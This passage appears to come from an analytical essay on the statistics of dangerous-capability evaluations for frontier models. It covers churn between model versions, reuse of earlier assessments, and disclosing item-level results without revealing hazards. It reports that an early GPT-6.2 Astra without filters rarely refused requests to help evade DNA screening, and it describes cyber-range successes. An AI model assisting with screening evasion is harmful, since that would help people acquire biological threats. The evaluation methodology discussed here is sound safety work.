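Some real tests have few items or produce scores close to their cutoffs. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of the two long virology tasks, against a cutoff of 0.80. In Bio-Probe, another biology test, OpenAI's models predict whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. The test draws on 21 unpublished experimental results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI describes it as exploratory. If scoring were simply right or wrong, one result would be worth almost 5 percentage points.

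A change in the testing software can move a score by more than 0.01. Anthropic updated its virology question test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, and two models switched places in the ranking.

| Model | Old version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. They couldn't have changed the result, because both models were far above the cutoff of 0.221. But similar shifts on the long virology tasks could have moved a score of 0.81 below 0.80. That probably wouldn't have changed the safeguards, since Anthropic was already treating its strongest models as having reached CB-1.

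Developers can use expert judgement to avoid relying on one score, but small groups of experts can disagree. Anthropic asked its testers to rate, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

In a separate exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert on language models, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the two specialist teams from those of the three generalist teams. The exercise tested something much closer to CB-2 than short questions do, but five teams are too few to measure a modest difference.

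### Reusing an earlier assessment

Developers often judge a new model partly by comparing it with one they have already assessed. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and applied the same protections as for the earlier Opus 4.8. It also concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test.

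Neither equal nor lower scores mean that the new model can do only what the old one could. Suppose an old version always solves 12 of 40 items, solves another 12 half the time and never solves the other 16. After an update, one item goes from always solved to never solved and another goes the opposite way. Both versions average 18. A typical comparison of one run each would find the following:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
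|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | 14 | 4 |
| **Old version wrong** | 4 | 18 |

Churn is 20%, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points and the 90% interval runs from −12 to +12 points. That interval is too wide to show even that the average is about the same. If the item that the new version now always solves is a harmful task, the old version's assessment no longer applies to that task, however precisely the tester measures the average.

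A model with a lower score can also gain on individual items. A model that scores 50% on 100 items could solve up to 40 that a 60% model missed. Such a large difference is unlikely between related models, but smaller ones occur. Xu and Wu found reliable gains for GPT-5.6 Sol on olympiad problems despite its lower score. Sonnet 5 scored lower on every test, which is stronger evidence against new abilities than one lower total but doesn't rule them out on single tasks.

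Two versions of a model can also share a name. The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer version that produced stronger cyber results. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. Chance could easily explain that rise, because two equally capable versions would show a gain at least this large about 18% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second network, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

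Safety depends on what a model refuses to do as well as on what it can do, and the two changed differently in GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models and no distinct jump. SecureBio also tested a version without the separate filters that OpenAI places around the model. Earlier models in this setup had often refused requests to help evade DNA screening, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused.

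SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. A developer who looked only at the ability scores and reused the safety assessment from GPT-6 Astra could have missed the change. But the change was in safeguards, so it doesn't show that there were item-level changes behind the ability scores.

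Developers do retest new models. Anthropic tests several versions during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology and chemistry evaluations for a single follow-on model. But trials that measure how much a model helps people are the most expensive evidence to collect and the easiest to skip. Anthropic says it may omit them if a model doesn't advance the capability frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

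That policy seems reasonable when a model is clearly weaker or already has the strictest safeguards. With Opus 5, for example, the comparison led Anthropic to keep protections in place. The policy is harder to defend when the earlier model was close to a threshold. Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. If a later model only matched Mythos 5's scores, the same uncertainty would apply to it, and it might also have item-level gains that the scores don't show.

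### Publishing results without publishing hazards

Outsiders need item-level results to calculate churn, but there are good reasons to keep dangerous-capability tests private. The questions and model responses may help someone cause harm. A list of the pathogens for which a model produced passing designs would also show an attacker where to start.

Publishing a test can also ruin it, because later models may memorize the answers. Anthropic is confident that its RNA and virus-shell tests avoid this problem because the sequences and objectives have never been public. Collecting new unpublished experiments is slow, so a developer can't easily replace a test like Bio-Probe once its answers are public.

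The marks for each item are less sensitive than the questions. A table of ones and zeros with random item numbers gives a future model nothing to memorize, and outsiders can use it to calculate any statistic that depends only on which answers were correct. On a very small test, though, a description elsewhere in the same document may reveal which item is which.

A developer can disclose still less and publish only summary counts. Yorke recommends that evaluations which rely on individual verdicts report the change in the total and the share of verdicts that changed, together with the same two figures for an unchanged rerun. Yorke mentions safety reviews and release decisions among the uses where individual verdicts matter. None of these figures identifies an item. For the invented 40-item test above, with ten runs of each version, a developer could publish the following:

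| Statistic | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average solved per run | 18 | 18 |
| Solved at least once in ten runs | 24 | 24 |
| Solved in all ten runs | 12 | 12 |
| Churn between reruns | 15% | 15% |

| Comparison of the two versions | Value |
|---|---|
| Both correct, lost, gained, both wrong | 14, 4, 4, 18 |
| Churn | 20% |
| Excess churn | 5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 |

The versions have identical individual statistics, even across repeated runs. Only the excess churn reveals the two reversals. A count of items that changed reliably would help distinguish these reversals from smaller shifts on more items. Like excess churn, the count wouldn't identify any of the items.

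More sensitive results could go to a smaller audience. SecureBio and the AI Security Institute already test models before or around their release, so they could check item-level changes and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic also redacts its regular risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on what it redacts, and the September system card says the public version omits many sensitive measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research.

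The law gives regulators some access to developers' reasoning. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own policy. What counts as a violation remains unclear, and a violation would be especially hard to establish if the company never specified in its policy which result would trigger a safeguard.

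Summary counts can show that a model gained four items, but even with more runs they can't show whether one of those items was the missing step in an attack. Someone with access to the test has to inspect the gains to find out. A developer could then publish how many harmful tasks each version completed from start to finish, without naming the tasks or the steps.
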